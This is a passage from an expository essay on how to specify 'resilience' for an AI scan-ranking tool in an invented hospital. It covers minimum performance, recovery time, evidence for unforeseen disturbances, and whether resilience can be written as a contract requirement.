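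The definition must specify β, the minimum time a recovery has to last. Suppose the hospital allows one hour below the minimum but sets no β. A tool could fail for 59 minutes, work for one minute and fail again, all night. It would be below the minimum about 98% of the time without breaking the one-hour limit. If each recovery must last at least 24 hours, the tool can spend no more than one hour in every 25 below the minimum.

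### The scan tool, completed

Here is how the invented hospital might fill in the nine items:

| Item | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The scan tool, the radiologists on duty and the supplier's on-call engineer |
| Protected function and beneficiaries | Urgent scans put first and read in time, measured separately for adults and children |
| Disturbances | A server failure, a faulty update or a new scanner, with up to 28 scans an hour; other events covered by spare staff and unannounced drills |
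| Minimum performance and time below it | 70% of normal, with at most one hour below it and at least 24 hours above it afterwards |
| Limits that always hold | No radiologist works more than 12 hours, and no images leave approved systems |
| Who may change what | Any radiologist may turn off the ranking; only the head of radiology may turn it back on or approve retraining |
| State to return to | The last version that passed the hospital's checks, or a new one that the head of radiology approves |
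| Costs passed to others | Emergency doctors help for at most one hour a night, and the hospital records every postponed scan |
| Evidence | Repeated tests of each listed disturbance, drills, and records of real incidents |

The hospital can now judge the two disruptions that had equal scores under the resilience triangle. In the deep one, it spends 2.5 hours below 70%, which is 1.5 hours too long, so the recovery fails. It never falls that low in the long one, so that recovery passes if the other conditions hold. To pass after the deep disruption, the hospital would have to recover at 10 points an hour instead of four.

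Chen and colleagues also measure how far a system beats or misses each limit, without combining the two results into one score. One recovery might come earlier, while another lasts longer. A recovery that misses the deadline always ranks below one that meets both limits, even if the late one lasts much longer.

The verdict depends on the minimum and the time limit the hospital chose. With a minimum of 85%, the system would spend 6.25 hours below it in the deep disruption and 5 hours in the long one, so both would fail. With a minimum of 70% and a limit of three hours, both would pass. The hospital should therefore set these numbers before anything goes wrong, and it should consult patients as well as the supplier, because the supplier may prefer an easy target.

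Judging the tool by uptime alone would give different results. Suppose that after a faulty update at noon, the tool still answers every request but puts only two of every five urgent scans first. By five o'clock, it has misranked 15 of 25 urgent scans. Its uptime is 100%, but Q has been at 40% for five hours, so the tool fails the definition. If the tool had instead crashed at noon and the radiologists had correctly sorted 24 of the 25 by hand, its uptime for the afternoon would have been zero, but Q would have been 96% and the hospital would have met its minimum throughout.

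The hospital also needs to plan how to notice a false ranking within the one-hour limit. INCOSE's slides list time to detect as something engineers can specify and test. If a radiologist checks the ranking every 30 minutes, needs 10 minutes to confirm a problem and takes 15 minutes to re-sort the queue, the total is at most 55 minutes. Only two or three urgent scans arrive in half an hour, so checking a small sample could easily miss them. She would have to glance at every scan the tool ranked low, which uses some of the time the tool was meant to save.

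### Evidence for events that nobody has listed

Nobody can list unforeseen disturbances, because anything on the list has been foreseen. According to the website of IWMI, an international water research institute, the same difficulty arises for farming and water supplies, and no existing set of indicators for general resilience removes the uncertainty.

One partial solution is to describe damage instead of its causes. ISO/IEC's draft notes that engineers don't always need to know the nature of an adversity if they understand what the system must deliver and how to restore it. *Resilience Quantification and its Support for Operational Resilience* (2026), which includes a manufacturing case study, defines a system's "resilience capacity" as the set of all combinations of damage from which it can recover without losing functions its users need, so a system with a larger set is more resilient.

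The hospital might count absent radiologists as one kind of damage and a useless ranking as another. It might cope with either but not both. It would not have to foresee every cause of an absence, because influenza, a strike or a blocked road could all keep the same radiologist at home. But someone still has to choose which kinds of damage to include. If the hospital never considered that images might carry the wrong patients' names, its calculation would not cover that error.

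A system that learns could in principle fill such gaps itself. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on mobile networks, describes learning as central to resilience but identifies several obstacles to achieving it with statistical machine learning, the basis of nearly all current AI. One is that a model learns from past data, which may contain nothing like the new event. Today's best agents can improvise in unfamiliar situations, but a hospital can't assume that they will improvise well or stay within its limits.

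The remaining evidence is indirect. Carpenter and colleagues faced a similar problem with lakes, because nobody can safely add phosphorus to a real lake until it turns green just to find its limit. They recommended surrogates, which are measurements that should rise or fall with resilience without measuring it directly. One surrogate for lakes is phosphorus in the surrounding soil, which builds up slowly while the water still looks clear.

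A hospital has slow changes of its own. Suppose ten radiologists can sort the queue by hand when the tool arrives, and two years later only three can. Q may have been 100% throughout, but the hospital is now much less able to do without the tool. Four kinds of evidence would help reveal this:

- **Spare staff:** how much extra work the people on duty could take on, and who could join them within an hour.
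- **Authority to act:** who can stop the tool or call for help at three in the morning, and whether staff know this.
- **Drills:** how people respond when managers disable something without telling them what or when.
- **Records of past adaptation:** what staff changed in earlier surprises, what it cost, and which attempts failed.

Spare capacity and past adaptation both have weaknesses as measures of resilience. Spare radiologists are no help if the images don't reach them, and staff who adapted well five years ago may have left. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) warns that many attempts to measure resilience have little relationship to it.

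The "adaptability delta", another measure in Lassiter and Bent's compendium, shows how a surrogate can mislead. It is an agent's performance after seeing a few examples of a new task minus its performance without any. An agent that improves from 40% to 70% scores 30 points, while one that improves from 85% to 90% scores only 5. The first has learned more from the examples, but the second would be more useful to a hospital facing a new situation.

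A supplier or hospital should report a test result, such as "The system met its minimum in tests of these disturbances", separately from a judgement, such as "We are prepared for other disturbances". It should also show readers the evidence behind the judgement.

### Can resilience be a requirement?

Woods and Hollnagel regard resilience as something a system does. On that view, writing it into a requirement could mislead people into thinking a system has resilience the way a bridge has a load limit. The Stockholm Resilience Centre similarly warns that reducing resilience to a few measurements can block deeper understanding.

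Engineers often write requirements for what a system must do. Brtis, McEvilley and Pennock (2021) studied examples from nuclear power, aviation and the International Space Station, and developed a template for such requirements in *Patterns for Resilience Requirements*. One of their examples is a hospital that loses outside power in bad weather. Backup power must reach every life-support circuit within 300 milliseconds, and the hospital must manage for up to 72 hours without maintenance or outside resources. This requirement describes performance during an event, and an inspector can test it by cutting the power.

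The objection is still partly right. A power cut is a foreseen disturbance, so passing that test shows robustness. A hospital can require spare staff, clear authority and regular drills, but it cannot guarantee success against every surprise. The hospital might also focus on the numbers in the requirement and neglect what they leave out. Observing ordinary work is still necessary, partly because it can reveal that a requirement protects the wrong thing.

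### Should the word be dropped?

If people have to specify nine things each time they use "resilience", they might do better to abandon the word. Some critics want to replace it for political reasons. According to Meerow and Newell, the geographers MacKinnon and Derickson proposed "resourcefulness" instead because they thought "resilience" favoured preserving the existing order over helping disadvantaged communities change it. Engineers already have narrower terms. ISO/IEC's draft defines robustness, graceful degradation and fault tolerance separately.

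Narrower terms are better for narrow claims, such as "robustness" for how well a tool handles blurred images. But the hospital's ability to get urgent scans read depends on the tool's fallback, the radiologists' skill and someone's authority to call for help. If separate departments manage these under separate names, each may do its part well without anyone checking that the parts work together.

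Meerow and Newell want to keep the word "resilience" for a similar reason. They call it a "boundary object", an idea flexible enough for different professions to share, but they want collaborators to agree on a definition before using it. An essay reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* also distinguishes the clearly specified concept in ecology from a vaguer one that helps scientists and practitioners communicate. A hospital and a supplier can start a conversation with the vaguer concept, but they need a specified one to write a contract.

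Some organizations can't avoid the word, because the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be "resilient." A supplier and a hospital can still attach a completed table like the one above to their contract, so that both know what the tool and its users must do under difficult conditions.
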